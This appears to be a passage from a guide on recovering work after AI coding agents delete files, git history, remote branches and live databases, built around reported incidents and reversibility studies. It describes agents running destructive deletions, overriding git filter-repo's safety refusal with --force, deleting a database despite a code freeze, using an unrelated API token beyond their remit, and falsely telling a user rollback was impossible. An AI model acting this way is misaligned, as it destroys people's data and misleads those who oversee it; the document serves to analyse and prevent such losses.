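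rikk3rt, in *Show HN*, a post on Hacker News, describes a loss that led to a tool for doing this. Claude Code ran `rm -rf`, which deletes folders and everything in them without asking. It followed a symbolic link, a file that points to another location, and deleted research notes and plans from the user's note-taking folder. The user's backup had failed to run for a month. The missing documents numbered more than 80 and had passed through more than 20 long sessions, too much text for one conversation with the model, so rikk3rt wrote a program, claude-file-recovery, that indexes all the logs and extracts each file as it stood at a chosen time. It recovered the files.

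Smaller losses may not need a special tool. In the same discussion, TIPSIO reported that an AI had run `git clean` and deleted a number of untracked changes. TIPSIO asked for help from Claude Code, which eventually found everything in its own session files.

According to rikk3rt, the tool can extract any file that Claude Code read, edited or wrote. It can't recover `notes.txt` if the developer wrote it in an editor and the agent never opened it. If the agent read the file on Monday and the developer extended it on Tuesday, the log has only Monday's version. A log is plain text, so it can't contain a database like `shop.db`, only any rows the agent printed. It may well contain the passwords from `.env`, which helps with recovery but leaves a second readable copy of them on the disk.

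Claude Code also deletes its logs after 30 days by default, as a commenter on the post, aragonite, pointed out. rikk3rt was still within that period and later raised the setting to 9,999 days. Anyone who discovers a loss late should first copy the logs somewhere safe.

A log may exist even when Claude Code doesn't offer to reopen the session. *Recovering a Claude Code session your picker will not show you* (Schipper, 2026) describes a crash that ended a session about two hours into a task. Afterwards `claude --resume` didn't list the session, but the complete transcript was still on disk a few folders away. Claude Code only adds text to the end of a transcript, so the crash hadn't damaged what was already there.

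An editor's own file history, which Graphite's guide also mentions, can recover files that the developer typed and the agent never read. Snapshots of the whole disk would recover files whether or not the agent had read them, as well as databases, but only if the developer had set up the snapshots before the accident.

### The web shop's untracked and ignored files

The table shows whether git can restore each file after the agent's action. "Unchanged" means that the action leaves the file alone.

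| What the agent does | `notes.txt`, untracked | `.env`, ignored | `shop.db`, ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes or overwrites the file from the shell | No | No | No |
| `git clean -f` | No | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| `git clean -f -x` | No | No | No |
| `git clean -f -X` | Unchanged | No | No |
| `git stash push -u` | Yes, from the stash | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| `git stash push -a` | Yes, from the stash | Yes, from the stash | Yes, from the stash |
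| Switches to a branch that tracks a file of the same name | Unchanged, because git refuses to switch | No | No |
| Hard-resets to a commit that contains a file of the same name | No | No | No |

Git treats `.env` and `shop.db` the same way, but they aren't equally hard to replace. The developer can rebuild `.env` from a template and look up the passwords or ask the hosting company for new ones. A setup script can recreate the structure of `shop.db`, but not test orders someone entered by hand. The notes are the least sensitive of the three and the hardest to replace, because no template or script could produce them.

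### Files elsewhere on the same machine

Most of a developer's files aren't in any repository. Any shell command the agent runs can reach the home directory, the folder that holds a user's documents, settings and usually projects. Willison (2025) quoted Claude's explanation of how Claude Code had deleted most of what was on a user's Mac. The command was `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three names are project folders, and `~/` means the home directory.

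Two similar cases followed in August 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* relays a Reddit post by a developer who had asked the model to back up a Windows computer. The agent was using a Unix-style shell, in which `/c/Users/` is another way of writing `C:\Users\`. It apparently mistook the `/c/Users/` path for a backup it had created in the wrong place and ran `rm -rf` on it, deleting the developer's whole profile folder. According to the post, the agent apologized and called it a typo.

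The other case began when Sebastien Guillemot, a developer who runs many agents, got tired of the files they left in `/tmp`, the system's folder for temporary files. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, he asked Claude Fable for a script that would give each agent its own folder there and delete that folder when the agent finished. He rejected the first version as too complicated. The model then began a safety review of its own script, during which Anthropic's safeguards switched the session to Opus 5 and then to the older Opus 4.8.

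Habbe (2026), in *AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn*, reports that the older model correctly noticed that a link inside the temporary folder could lead the script to delete files elsewhere. It therefore built a deletion tool meant to touch only temporary files. To test the tool, the model tried to delete Guillemot's real home directory, expecting the tool to refuse.

Accounts differ on what failed. Guillemot's post, reproduced in PCWPlus' *Egy AI-ügynök törölt 700 GB-nyi fontos adatot*, says only that the agent ran `rm -rf` on the home directory to test a sandbox and that the sandbox didn't work. 24 Канал's *Искусственный интеллект Claude случайно удалил 700 гигабайт данных с компьютера разработчика* (2026), citing Tom's Hardware, reports that the test correctly identified the home directory as a dangerous target, but that the script then reused the same variable in its clean-up and deleted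 the directory. In either version, an empty folder would have worked just as well for the test. Guillemot tried to stop the deletion but lost some 700 gigabytes, though the contents of `/tmp` survived.

Guillemot had no daily backups and pieced data together from git, session logs and Nix, which can rebuild a computer's installed software from a written description. 24 Канал reports that this recovered part of the data, while PCWPlus reports that it recovered most of it. The data from git presumably came largely from remote repositories, since a repository in the home directory would have been deleted along with everything else. Claude Code normally keeps its session logs in the home directory too, so Guillemot may have been lucky that any of them survived.

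## What if the agent rewrites or destroys the repository itself?

Git keeps the staging area, the reflog, the stash list and the object store inside `.git`, which the operating system treats as an ordinary folder. A command that deletes the whole project also deletes `.git`, so the developer loses both the work and Git's record of it.

Partial damage is less serious, depending on the part:

| Part of `.git` | What it contains | If an agent deletes only this part |
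|---|---|---|
| `index` | The staging area: a list of tracked files, each with the code of a stored version | `git reset` rebuilds the list from the last commit. Versions that were only staged stay in the object store without names |
| `logs` | The reflogs | Branches still work, but commits that no branch leads to are harder to find |
| `refs` | The pointers for branches | Git no longer recognises the folder as a repository until someone recreates the pointers, for example from the reflogs |
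| `objects` | The object store, with all commits and file contents | Git has nothing left on this machine to restore from |

If the agent deletes only `.git`, the developer still has the current version of every file but loses the older versions, the stashes and any unpushed commits. A developer with a remote can clone it into a second folder and move the clone's `.git` into the project. `git status` then lists everything that differs from the last push.

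### The 48,000-file case

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project on a Windows computer in 103 seconds. The project was a set of programs for analysing historical data on stock options. According to 24 Канал's *Claude Code видалив 48 000 файлів користувача, а потім просто перепросив* (2026), the developer had told the agent to work on copies of the files it needed and leave the originals alone. The first ten of eleven repair jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", a copy of the project in which the agent could test fixes safely.

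*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. The agent found that the existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so it wrote one that deleted the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like normal Windows folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk, in this case in the live project. Deleting a junction doesn't harm the folder it points to, but instead of deleting the junctions, the agent's script followed them and deleted the files in the live project.

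The script logged 55,550 deletions. The agent was supposed to delete 7,332 of those files, which were in the old mirror, but the developer counted the other 48,218 as live files. The instruction to leave the originals alone didn't protect them, because every path the script followed would have begun with the mirror's folder. The script deleted more than 500 files a second, so the developer had no realistic chance to step in. It had already finished when the agent said it had broken something and told the developer to stop and read.

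The deletion also reached `.git`. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the index survived but the stored file contents and the history did not. Git could therefore still list thousands of file names but couldn't restore the files. For each name, the index has only the hash of a blob, and the blob, which holds the file's contents, was stored separately in the object store. A command such as `git restore` looks up the hash, finds no blob and fails.

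The developer admitted to having no current copy in a remote repository. With one, `git clone` would have restored every tracked file and the whole history as of the last push. It might not have restored all 48,218 files, because programs that analyse market data often keep the data out of git, and the published accounts don't include a count of the tracked files.

Everything known about the case comes from the developer's own post, which is no longer on Reddit. According to InternetUA, it was probably removed because it included a photograph of a screen. Antipov points out that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss, and TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reported that Claude Code "allegedly" deleted the files. The mechanism is believable, though. Deletion scripts that follow links are an old problem, and rikk3rt lost a folder of research notes to Claude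 Code through a symbolic link.

The post drew more than 1,400 replies in five days, few of them sympathetic. A bot that summarised the thread reported unanimous agreement that the developer had ignored basic development practice. Commenters advised the developer to use git and push regularly to a remote such as GitHub. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* repeated this advice as a lesson about "using version control systems like GitHub".

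The developer was using git, but the agent's script also destroyed the project's repository, which had thousands of files in it. Committing every five minutes would not have helped unless the developer had also pushed the commits to another machine, such as a GitHub server. For someone already in this position, a few commenters suggested file-recovery software and Windows shadow copies, which are disk snapshots that Windows can keep.

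### A history rewrite that included the backup

Agents can also destroy history while doing roughly what the developer asked. Developers sometimes want to change old commits, most often to remove a file that should never have been committed. Each commit's hash depends partly on the previous commit's hash, so changing one commit changes its hash and those of all later commits. A tool that "rewrites history" therefore builds a second series of commits and moves the branch to it. After an ordinary rewrite with `git rebase`, the original commits stay in the object store, and the developer can find them through the reflog.

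`git filter-repo` is a separate tool for removing files from a project's entire history. By default, it rewrites every branch, empties the reflogs and runs garbage collection without the usual waiting period. This is useful for permanently removing a password, but it also means the normal ways of undoing a mistake are gone almost immediately.

*How I recovered code that Claude lost* is a developer's account of such a mistake. The developer had told Claude Code to rewrite the history of a project to remove a file completely. The project had never been pushed to GitHub. The agent created a backup branch, `backup/pre-history-rewrite`, and then started `git filter-repo`. By default, the tool runs only in a fresh clone, but the agent bypassed this restriction with `--force`.

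When the job was done, the agent reported that only 7 commits remained where it had expected about 32. It said it had combined two filtering operations, one that removed files and one that ran a script on each commit, without checking how they would interact.

A backup branch protects commits during a reset or a rebase because those commands move only one branch. But `git filter-repo` rewrote the backup along with everything else, leaving both branches pointing to the same commit. Garbage collection then deleted the original commits. The developer mostly blames "a series of operator errors", including the failure to push.

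The refusal that the agent overrode was meant to prevent this. GitHub's guide to removing sensitive data from a repository, *从存储库中删除敏感数据*, has the developer make a new clone and run `git filter-repo` only there. If the result looks wrong, they can delete the clone and start again, because the original folder hasn't changed. The rewrite becomes irreversible only when they push it.

GitHub also advises revoking a leaked password first, and notes that this may make the rewrite unnecessary. If someone had accidentally committed the web shop's `.env`, changing the passwords in it would be safer than asking an agent to purge the file, and would be necessary either way.

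### What the session logs could rebuild

Claude Code had written the whole project, so its session logs contained most of the text. The developer spent a few hours guiding the agent through them and recovered the files, most of them complete, but not the commits. rikk3rt's tool, which extracts files from the same kind of log, would not have recovered the commits either.

The developer then spent three days on a second tool, claude-code-replay, which rebuilds the commits as well. The logs also include each `git add` and `git commit` the agent ran. If someone runs the same commands in the same order, on files in the same state, git will create the same commits.

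Getting the files into the same state was the hard part. The logged file edits leave out changes typed in an editor and files generated by commands. The first recovery therefore lacked `go.mod`, a generated file that a Go project needs in order to build. Claude Code's snapshots for its rewind feature filled some gaps but weren't complete. Many of the logged commands also did several things at once, some of which would fail or do damage if rerun in an empty folder.

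The developer tried to sort the commands with fixed rules and gave up. Sending all of them to Claude at once worked only one time, for one project. The developer finally succeeded by sending them in batches of at most 100, with a list of the files that should exist at that point, and having Claude decide whether to rerun each command, run part of it or leave it out.

The developer tested the tool three times on each of three projects whose full history had survived. Eight of the nine runs succeeded, producing files byte-for-byte identical to the originals. The commit codes also matched, as long as the author's name and the time zone were the same. Matching the codes is a demanding test, because a commit's code changes if anything in it or in any earlier commit differs. The ninth run failed because the conversation exceeded an older model's limit.

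These results are good, but the developer claims success only for projects that Claude Code has created from start to finish. In the web shop, whose developer edits `prices.js` by hand, the replayed commits would lack those edits, and later commands that depended on them might fail. Rebuilding from logs also takes far more work than cloning a remote, which would have returned the original commits in a few seconds.

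### What a force-push does

A remote protects pushed commits from anything that happens on the developer's machine, but an agent can change the remote too. When the agent runs `git push`, git normally uses the developer's saved login, so the host can't distinguish the agent's push from the developer's.

Suppose the agent has reset the web shop's main branch, removing two commits, `52ce07d` and `b81f3a9`, that the developer had already pushed. The agent now tries to update the remote.

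1. It runs `git push`. The remote's branch contains two commits that the local branch doesn't lead to, so the push would drop them, and git refuses it.
2. The agent runs `git push --force`. This skips the check, and the remote moves its branch back to the older commit.
3. The two commits stay in the remote's object store, but no branch leads to them. Anyone who clones the project from now on gets a history without them.

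A force-push is the normal way to update the remote after deliberately rewriting history, which is one reason an agent may use one when git rejects a push.

In this example the developer can find both commits in the local reflog and push them again. But if a colleague pushed a fix an hour ago and the developer's machine never fetched it, the agent's force-push removes the fix from the branch and the developer's reflog has no record of it. The colleague still has a copy and can push it again, but it may take a while for anyone to notice the loss, because nothing in the colleague's own folder changes when the remote does.

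The broadest form of the command is `git push --force --mirror`, which makes every branch and tag on the remote match the local repository and deletes those that exist only on the remote. GitHub uses it in its guide to removing sensitive data and warns that it discards any changes other people have made in the meantime. If the agent in the filter-repo case had had a remote and had run this command after the bad rewrite, it would have replaced the good history on the remote too.

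### Where the overwritten commits survive

GitHub wrote that guide for people who want a commit to disappear. Its list of places where a commit may remain after a force-push is just as useful to someone who wants one back:

- clones and forks of the repository (a fork is a copy under another account on the host)
- pages on GitHub that show a commit directly by its code
- pull requests that refer to the commit

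GitHub warns that a colleague with an old clone can bring the deleted history back by running `git pull` and then `git push`. This is a nuisance if the history was deleted to remove leaked data, but the same steps can recover history deleted by accident.

Pull requests are the most dependable of the three, because GitHub marks their references as read-only. A force-push can't move them, even one that overwrites every branch. If the lost commits were part of pull request number 12, the developer can copy them into a new branch with one command:

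```
$ git fetch origin pull/12/head:rescued
```

Commits that were never in a pull request usually survive as well. According to GitHub's *Scaling Git’s garbage collection* (2022), GitHub normally keeps data that no branch or tag leads to, and when it does remove such data, it is usually to get rid of a password or key. Examples of this data include a file that someone force-pushed over and the contents of a branch that someone deleted without merging.

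In *How I Scanned all of GitHub's "Oops Commits" for Leaked Secrets*, security researcher Brizinov tested whether GitHub keeps overwritten commits. Brizinov pushed a file containing a password to a new repository, reset the branch to the previous commit and force-pushed. A fresh clone contained no trace of the file, but anyone with the first four characters of the commit's hash could still open it on GitHub's website, under a notice that it belonged to no branch. Brizinov also found an overwritten commit in someone else's project that GitHub still had ten years later, and concluded that GitHub keeps these commits "from what we can tell, forever".

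The developer therefore needs the commit's code, and GitHub has a page for finding it. GitHub's *Using the activity view to see changes to a repository* describes a list of pushes, force-pushes and branch changes, each with the account that made it. A developer can filter the list to force-pushes and compare the branch before and after. Until the view appeared, people had to ask GitHub's support staff for this information, according to GitHub's *View repository pushes on the new activity view* (2023). Now anyone with read access can look it up. With the full code, two commands bring the commit back to the developer's machine:

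```
$ git fetch origin <full code of the lost commit>
$ git branch rescued FETCH_HEAD
```

Brizinov's scanning tool fetches overwritten commits in the same way. Anyone with read access can do this, but putting the commits back on the shared branch requires write access. An agent usually pushes with the developer's login, so the activity view will show the developer's name next to the agent's force-push.

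GH Archive can also help people find lost commits from public projects. This independent project has recorded public activity on GitHub for many years, including the hashes of commits that force-pushes removed. Brizinov used it to search every such force-push since 2020 and found thousands of passwords and keys that still worked. Because commits usually survive a force-push, people can often recover good work after one, but force-pushing is a poor way for an agent to take back a leaked `.env`.

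### How far to rely on the host

GitHub makes an exception to the normal practice described in its 2022 statement when a repository's owner asks it to remove sensitive data. Support staff then remove the affected pull requests, clear the cached pages and run garbage collection on the server. The same clean-up could also remove other unreferenced commits in the repository. In a thread about GitHub's practice on public-inbox, a mirror of git's mailing list, a developer explains that their team's clean-ups move expired objects to a separate backup repository. That backup is for repairing damaged repositories, and ordinary users can't browse it.

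Other hosts may keep less. By default, a plain git server can delete unreferenced objects once they are two weeks old. It also usually keeps no reflog, so there may be no record of where a branch pointed before the force-push. After an accident there, the best place to look is another person's clone, as soon as possible.

An agent whose login has enough permissions can also delete the whole repository from the host. GitHub's page on restoring deleted repositories, *恢复已删除的仓库*, gives a limit of 90 days. The owner of a personal account or organisation can restore its repositories from its settings. A deleted repository can take up to an hour to appear in the list there, and it is restored without its team permissions.

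The main exception is a repository that still has forks. Its owner can't restore it alone and has to ask GitHub's support staff, who help with this only on paid plans. A developer without a paid plan could still recover much of the history by cloning a fork. Leon reports in *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub* that data from deleted repositories and forks remains accessible indefinitely, and that GitHub designed it this way. That may help someone who knows a particular commit's hash, but it doesn't restore the repository.

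### The web shop's remote

At the start of the session, the web shop's remote has every commit. The table assumes that the host is GitHub, that nobody has forked the project and that the developer notices the damage within a few days. The last column covers commits that the agent or the developer makes during the session but doesn't push.

| What the agent does | Can the developer restore the pushed commits? | Can the developer restore unpushed commits? |
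|---|---|---|
| Deletes `.git` or the whole project folder | Yes, by cloning the remote | No |
| Runs `git filter-repo` in the project folder and doesn't push | Yes, by cloning the remote | No |
| Force-pushes an older version of a branch | Yes, from the local reflog or from GitHub | Yes, from the local repository |
| Runs `git filter-repo` and force-pushes the result | Usually, from GitHub, with the commit's code from the activity view | No |
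| Deletes the repository on GitHub | Yes, from the local repository, or from GitHub within 90 days | Unchanged |
| Deletes the project folder and the repository on GitHub | Yes, from GitHub within 90 days | No |

A single session damages both copies only in the fourth and sixth rows. In those cases the developer depends on what GitHub has kept, unless the host was set to refuse force-pushes or there is a third copy the agent can't reach.

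## Which agent mistakes take effect outside the repository?

Git restores files, but a coding agent can also change things that aren't files in the project, such as the orders in a customer database or the servers a company rents. Programmers call these things the program's state. The code that creates or alters the state is often in the repository, but restoring that code doesn't undo the changes it made to the state.

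### Code and the data it changes

Suppose the agent is fixing the web shop's discount codes and notices a column called `old_discount` in the live customer database. It concludes that nothing uses the column. In fact, the column records discounts the developer has promised to individual customers. The agent writes a migration, a script that changes a database's structure, and runs it with the password from `.env`:

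```
ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN old_discount;
```

The developer can delete the migration file or return the whole folder to the last commit. Neither changes the database, which runs on another machine and has already carried out the command. Many migrations come with a reverse script, which here would be:

```
ALTER TABLE customers ADD COLUMN old_discount integer;
```

This creates an empty column with the old name. The script can restore the column's structure because it contains the definition, but it can't restore the discounts, which were stored only in the database.

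Restoring only the code can break the shop, since an older version that reads `old_discount` will fail if the column is missing. Replit's *Data recovery*, a help page from a company that hosts programs and their databases, warns that restoring either the code or the database leaves the other unchanged. Users who need both have to restore the database, roll the code back to the matching point and publish the program again.

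To get the discounts back, the developer needs a copy of the database from before the migration. Loading last night's backup over the live database would erase today's orders, so it is safer to load it into a second database and copy the one column across. Without an older copy, the discounts may be unrecoverable. In *URGENT*, delfinaspais-cl (2025) asked the hosting company Railway for help after what the post calls an automatic migration from Cursor wiped all the data in a live database. The only backups the user could find dated from after the loss.

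Many teams describe their cloud servers in text files, keep those files in git and use a program such as Terraform to create the servers from them. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case in which Claude Code ran `terraform destroy` and removed the live systems of DataTalks.Club. A developer can use the files in git to rebuild the same servers, including a database server with the right name and size, but the new database will be empty.

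### Replit's deletion of SaaStr's database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nobody may change anything, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. On about the ninth day of the project, the agent deleted the app's live database anyway. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

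The agent could reach the live data because Replit at the time gave each app a single database for both development and real use. SaaStr had assumed there were two. According to SaaStr, the agent responded to empty query results by running destructive commands.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the shared database could explain a loss like this. They built an offline project under a code freeze and asked agents to fix a bug in it. The project's tests used the live database in one version and a temporary one in the other, and everything else was the same. Current models wiped the live rows in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 with the temporary one. The researchers had no access to Replit's logs, and running a test suite isn't quite what SaaStr describes, so the experiment supports the general cause better than the exact sequence of events. Most developers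 would want an agent to run the tests after a bug fix, but in this setup doing so can delete live data, and a review of the changed files would show only the fix.

Lemkin got the data back, although the agent had told him that Replit's rollback feature didn't cover databases and that it had destroyed every version. In his next post, reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, but his own post is the better evidence. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollbacks as reverting database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent answered wrongly because it had no access to Replit's internal documentation. Lemkin nearly gave up on data he could restore with a built-in feature, and he told Fortune he would now challenge such a statement.

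The rollback worked because Replit's checkpoints included the database as well as the code. A git commit made at the same moment would have contained only the code. Unlike restoring files with git, rolling back discarded every database change made since the checkpoint, including correct ones.

Replit has since separated the development database from the live one. According to its help page, users must select "Database" as an extra option to roll back the development database. They can restore the live database to a chosen point in the past 7 days on the Core plan, or 28 days on Pro and Teams.

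### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss of its live database about 30 hours afterwards in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He writes that Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's test environment on 24 April 2026 when it ran into a mismatch in some login details. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage disk on which Railway, the company's host, kept a database.

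To do this, the agent needed an API token, a code that lets a program use an online service on someone's behalf. It found one in an unrelated file and sent a single request to delete the volume, which belonged to the live database. When Crane asked why, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's later account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but the request itself isn't in dispute, since Railway published the same command.

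Later retellings have changed the facts. In *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, Smith (2026) writes that the agent used a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and then searched for the backups. In both first-hand accounts, the agent used a Railway token and made one request. According to Crane, that request also deleted the backups, because Railway kept them on the same volume.

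Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane had created it to manage web addresses and complains that every Railway token had full permissions. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that this one covered the whole account, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make it obvious which kind to pick.

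The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from the rental firms that were Crane's customers, and the firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began reconstructing the missing bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and the payment service Stripe. Stripe kept billing some newer customers who no longer had an account in the database.

Railway recovered the data three days after the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes it as restored "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab says the customer has all of it back. Abdelwahab mentions that Railway keeps off-site copies in case a data centre fails, but doesn't say outright that the recovered data came from them. A reply on Railway's forum says it came from a snapshot.

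Crane could not have counted on this. Eleven days earlier, a Railway user had deleted the wrong volume with the same command, apparently without an agent, and asked whether Railway had a copy (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). An employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Railway already gave volumes deleted through its website a 48-hour grace period, and after the PocketOS case it extended this to volumes deleted by a program (Railway, 2026, *Undoable volume deletes*).

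The grace period covers the loss of a whole volume, but it doesn't help if someone logs in to a working database and deletes its contents. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad describes how a command erased a small business's bookings, customers and financial records. The owner asked for the same rescue that PocketOS had received, but was told that Railway's safeguards apply to its infrastructure, and that a valid command inside a customer's database isn't an infrastructure event. The owner then had to try to rebuild the data from the database's internal log of changes.

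An agent in the web shop would most likely cause this second kind of loss, because the password in `.env` is for the database itself.

Railway also treats its own agent's actions as the customer's. *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error* (denseflux, 2026) describes a user who asked Railway's agent to install a second program next to a live application. According to the post, the agent connected the new program to the live database, and this overwrote the data. The user's plan didn't include backups, and Railway's support bot refused to restore the data, saying that users are responsible for what the agent does on their behalf.

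### Azure resources that nobody needed

An agent can also do harm by creating things. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), a study of problems that users reported on GitHub, describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up a small development dataset on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The agent didn't check the size of the dataset, the price levels or what the developer already had. It chose a database meant for large companies at $375 a month and added duplicate web hosting and storage. The setup worked, and no warning appeared.

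Six months later the developer received a bill for $2,400. The right setup would have cost about $30.

Git could have restored every file the agent edited, but that wouldn't have changed the bill, because Azure charges for running resources regardless of what is in the repository. Deleting the resources stops further charges, but only Microsoft could return the money already spent, and the study doesn't mention a refund. Al Hasan and Biswas give the case their highest severity score, which they reserve for immediate and irreversible harm. "Immediate" seems wrong here, because the database accounts for $2,250 of the total in six equal instalments, and a developer who had looked at the first month's bill would have avoided most of the loss.

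### Leaked secrets and sent messages

Restoring files doesn't help after a secret leaves the machine, because the harm comes from someone else knowing it. Suppose the web shop's agent decides that the project won't run without its settings. It adds `.env` with `git add -f`, which overrides the ignore list, then commits and pushes it. The developer notices ten minutes later and has the agent remove the file in a new commit, but the previous commit still contains the passwords.

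The git features that preserve work also preserve the leaked passwords. The developer's reflog still points to the commit, any clone a colleague made during those ten minutes contains it, and GitHub will normally keep it even after a force-push. Even if the developer gets every copy erased, a stranger might already have read the passwords.

The developer therefore has to change the passwords and should check whether anyone logged in with the old ones. This works only for secrets that can be replaced. If the agent had pushed an export of the customer table, the developer could not change the names and home addresses of the 4,000 customers in it.

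Messages an agent sends also take effect outside the repository. If the agent tests the discount codes by emailing one to every customer, the developer can apologise and cancel or honour the codes, but can't unsend the emails. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) treats any message deliberately sent to outsiders as irreversible, even on a service that lets the sender delete it afterwards, because the recipients may already have read it.

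### When an action is exactly reversible

Waghmare and Sufi's study, published in November 2026, tries to say in advance which actions an agent can take back. For exact restoration it sets three conditions:

- Someone recorded the earlier state in full, before the action or in a version history.
- The person or agent concerned can write that state back without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen the changed state, received it or acted on it.

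An edit to a committed file in a private repository meets all three conditions, but the PocketOS recovery meets only one, even if it restored every row. Railway had a copy of the data, but Crane couldn't restore it without Railway, and the rental firms had spent a weekend working without their bookings before the recovery.

The study defines five classes of actions and uses them to classify 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. The shop examples in the table don't come from the study.

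| Class | What it means | Tools | Example in the web shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | 333 | Reading the list of orders |
| R1, restorable | The action meets all three conditions | 31 | Editing `cart.js` after a commit |
| R2, compensable | A further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | 18 | Creating an empty table in the database |
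| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 | Deleting a volume that only the host's staff can restore |
| R4, irreversible | The action discloses something, or destroys it beyond recovery | 115 | Emailing every customer |

Tools whose changes are irreversible make up about a fifth of all the tools and more than half of the 203 that change anything. Tools whose changes can be restored exactly, which people who trust git to undo mistakes assume is the normal case, make up about 6% of the total.

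These figures are rough. Waghmare and Sufi prepared the ratings with AI assistance and call them drafts. One of the two then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148, mostly by approving an AI's proposals in batches. Only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the drafts, while 67 were more severe and 6 were milder.

The disagreement was greatest over the restorable tools, where the review left 1 of 31 in that class and moved the other 30 to more severe ones. It kept 30 of the 34 sampled irreversible tools in their original class. Much of the disagreement depended on assumptions, such as whether an outsider might have noticed a change. The draft classifications may therefore overstate how much can be undone, though one assisted reviewer isn't enough to establish this. The figures also count tools rather than how often agents use them, so they don't show how often a session will include something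 irreversible.

### Undoing that loses something else

The study also tried several undo procedures, including git's own, on small test projects. The draft ratings list `git commit` as restorable with `git reset --soft HEAD~1`, and this worked for an ordinary commit in both test repositories.

The soft reset failed to fully undo the agent's commit when that commit completed a merge. During a merge, git records the incoming branch in `.git`. The reset restored the branch, the staging area and the files to their earlier state, but not this record. If the developer then committed again, git would create an ordinary commit with one parent, and the history would no longer show that the other branch had been merged. This exception is narrow, because the tests didn't count the reflog, where the developer could still find the original merge commit, and Waghmare and Sufi don't rule out that another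 procedure would work.

Other people's later work is a more serious problem. In one test, the same reset took a colleague's later commit off the branch and left the agent's commit in place, because `HEAD~1` means one step back from the newest commit, whoever made it.

In a test with SQLite, a small database program that keeps everything in one file, the agent's tool created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the researchers undid the agent's action by deleting the table. This returned the database to its original state by every measure they used, but it also deleted the other person's row. A check that compares only the state before the mistake with the state after the repair would not have detected the loss.

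A procedure that checked for later changes before undoing anything did better. It refused to delete the table, which preserved the row but left the agent's action in place for a person to sort out. To undo an altered value, the researchers saved the original before the agent's change and restored it only if nobody had changed that row since. This reversed the agent's change without affecting a later change to a different row.

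Databases have their own undo command, `ROLLBACK`, which cancels changes that the database hasn't yet made final. It couldn't undo the updates here, because the agent's tool made each one final before returning a result.

The researchers chose these cases to test particular claims and ran each on two artificial examples, so the results show what can go wrong but not how often. But later work does accumulate in a live database like the web shop's. Customers keep ordering while the developer looks for the agent's mistake, and a full restore would erase more of those orders with every hour that passes.

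### Running the agent again after a restore

After restoring the files, a developer will often ask the agent to try again, but the first attempt's effects outside the repository remain. Suppose the agent refunds 40 customers overcharged by a faulty discount code, then garbles `checkout.js`. The developer returns the project to the last commit, starts a new session and repeats the request. The restored files contain no record of the refunds, so the agent may refund all 40 customers again.

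The risk is greater if the developer also rewinds the agent's conversation to an earlier checkpoint, since that removes the other record of what the agent did. Waghmare and Sufi point to ACRFence, a tool that keeps a separate list of irreversible effects so that a restored agent doesn't repeat them.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a remedy for a similar case, in which a program crashes after an outside action but before recording that it succeeded. Before acting, the program saves what it is about to do under a unique code and sends that code with the request. A second attempt uses the same code, so the receiving service can return the earlier result instead of acting again. For the refunds, this works only if the payment company supports such codes and the saved list survives the restore. If the list is kept in a tracked file, the restore would return it to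 its old version too.

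## How often is the damage recoverable in reported cases?

The developers in the earlier cases recovered anywhere from every line to nothing, and individual cases can't show which outcome is typical. Two research groups have counted outcomes across hundreds of public complaints. A third studied ordinary sessions and found very different results.

### Outcomes in 290 public reports

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Most were GitHub issues (205), and the rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US National Vulnerability Database (11). Claude Code accounts for 97 of the reports and Codex for 61. The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

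The researchers sorted the 290 reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits in which someone had demonstrated an attack, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. The figures on damage cover only the 207 incidents and exploits. The researchers first went through 100 reports by hand to work out the categories, and an AI agent then labelled all 290. They compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed the rest by hand and refined the definitions as they went. They don't state how often the agent's labels matched theirs.

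| Outcome | Share of reports with a known outcome | Reports, if all 207 outcomes were known | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
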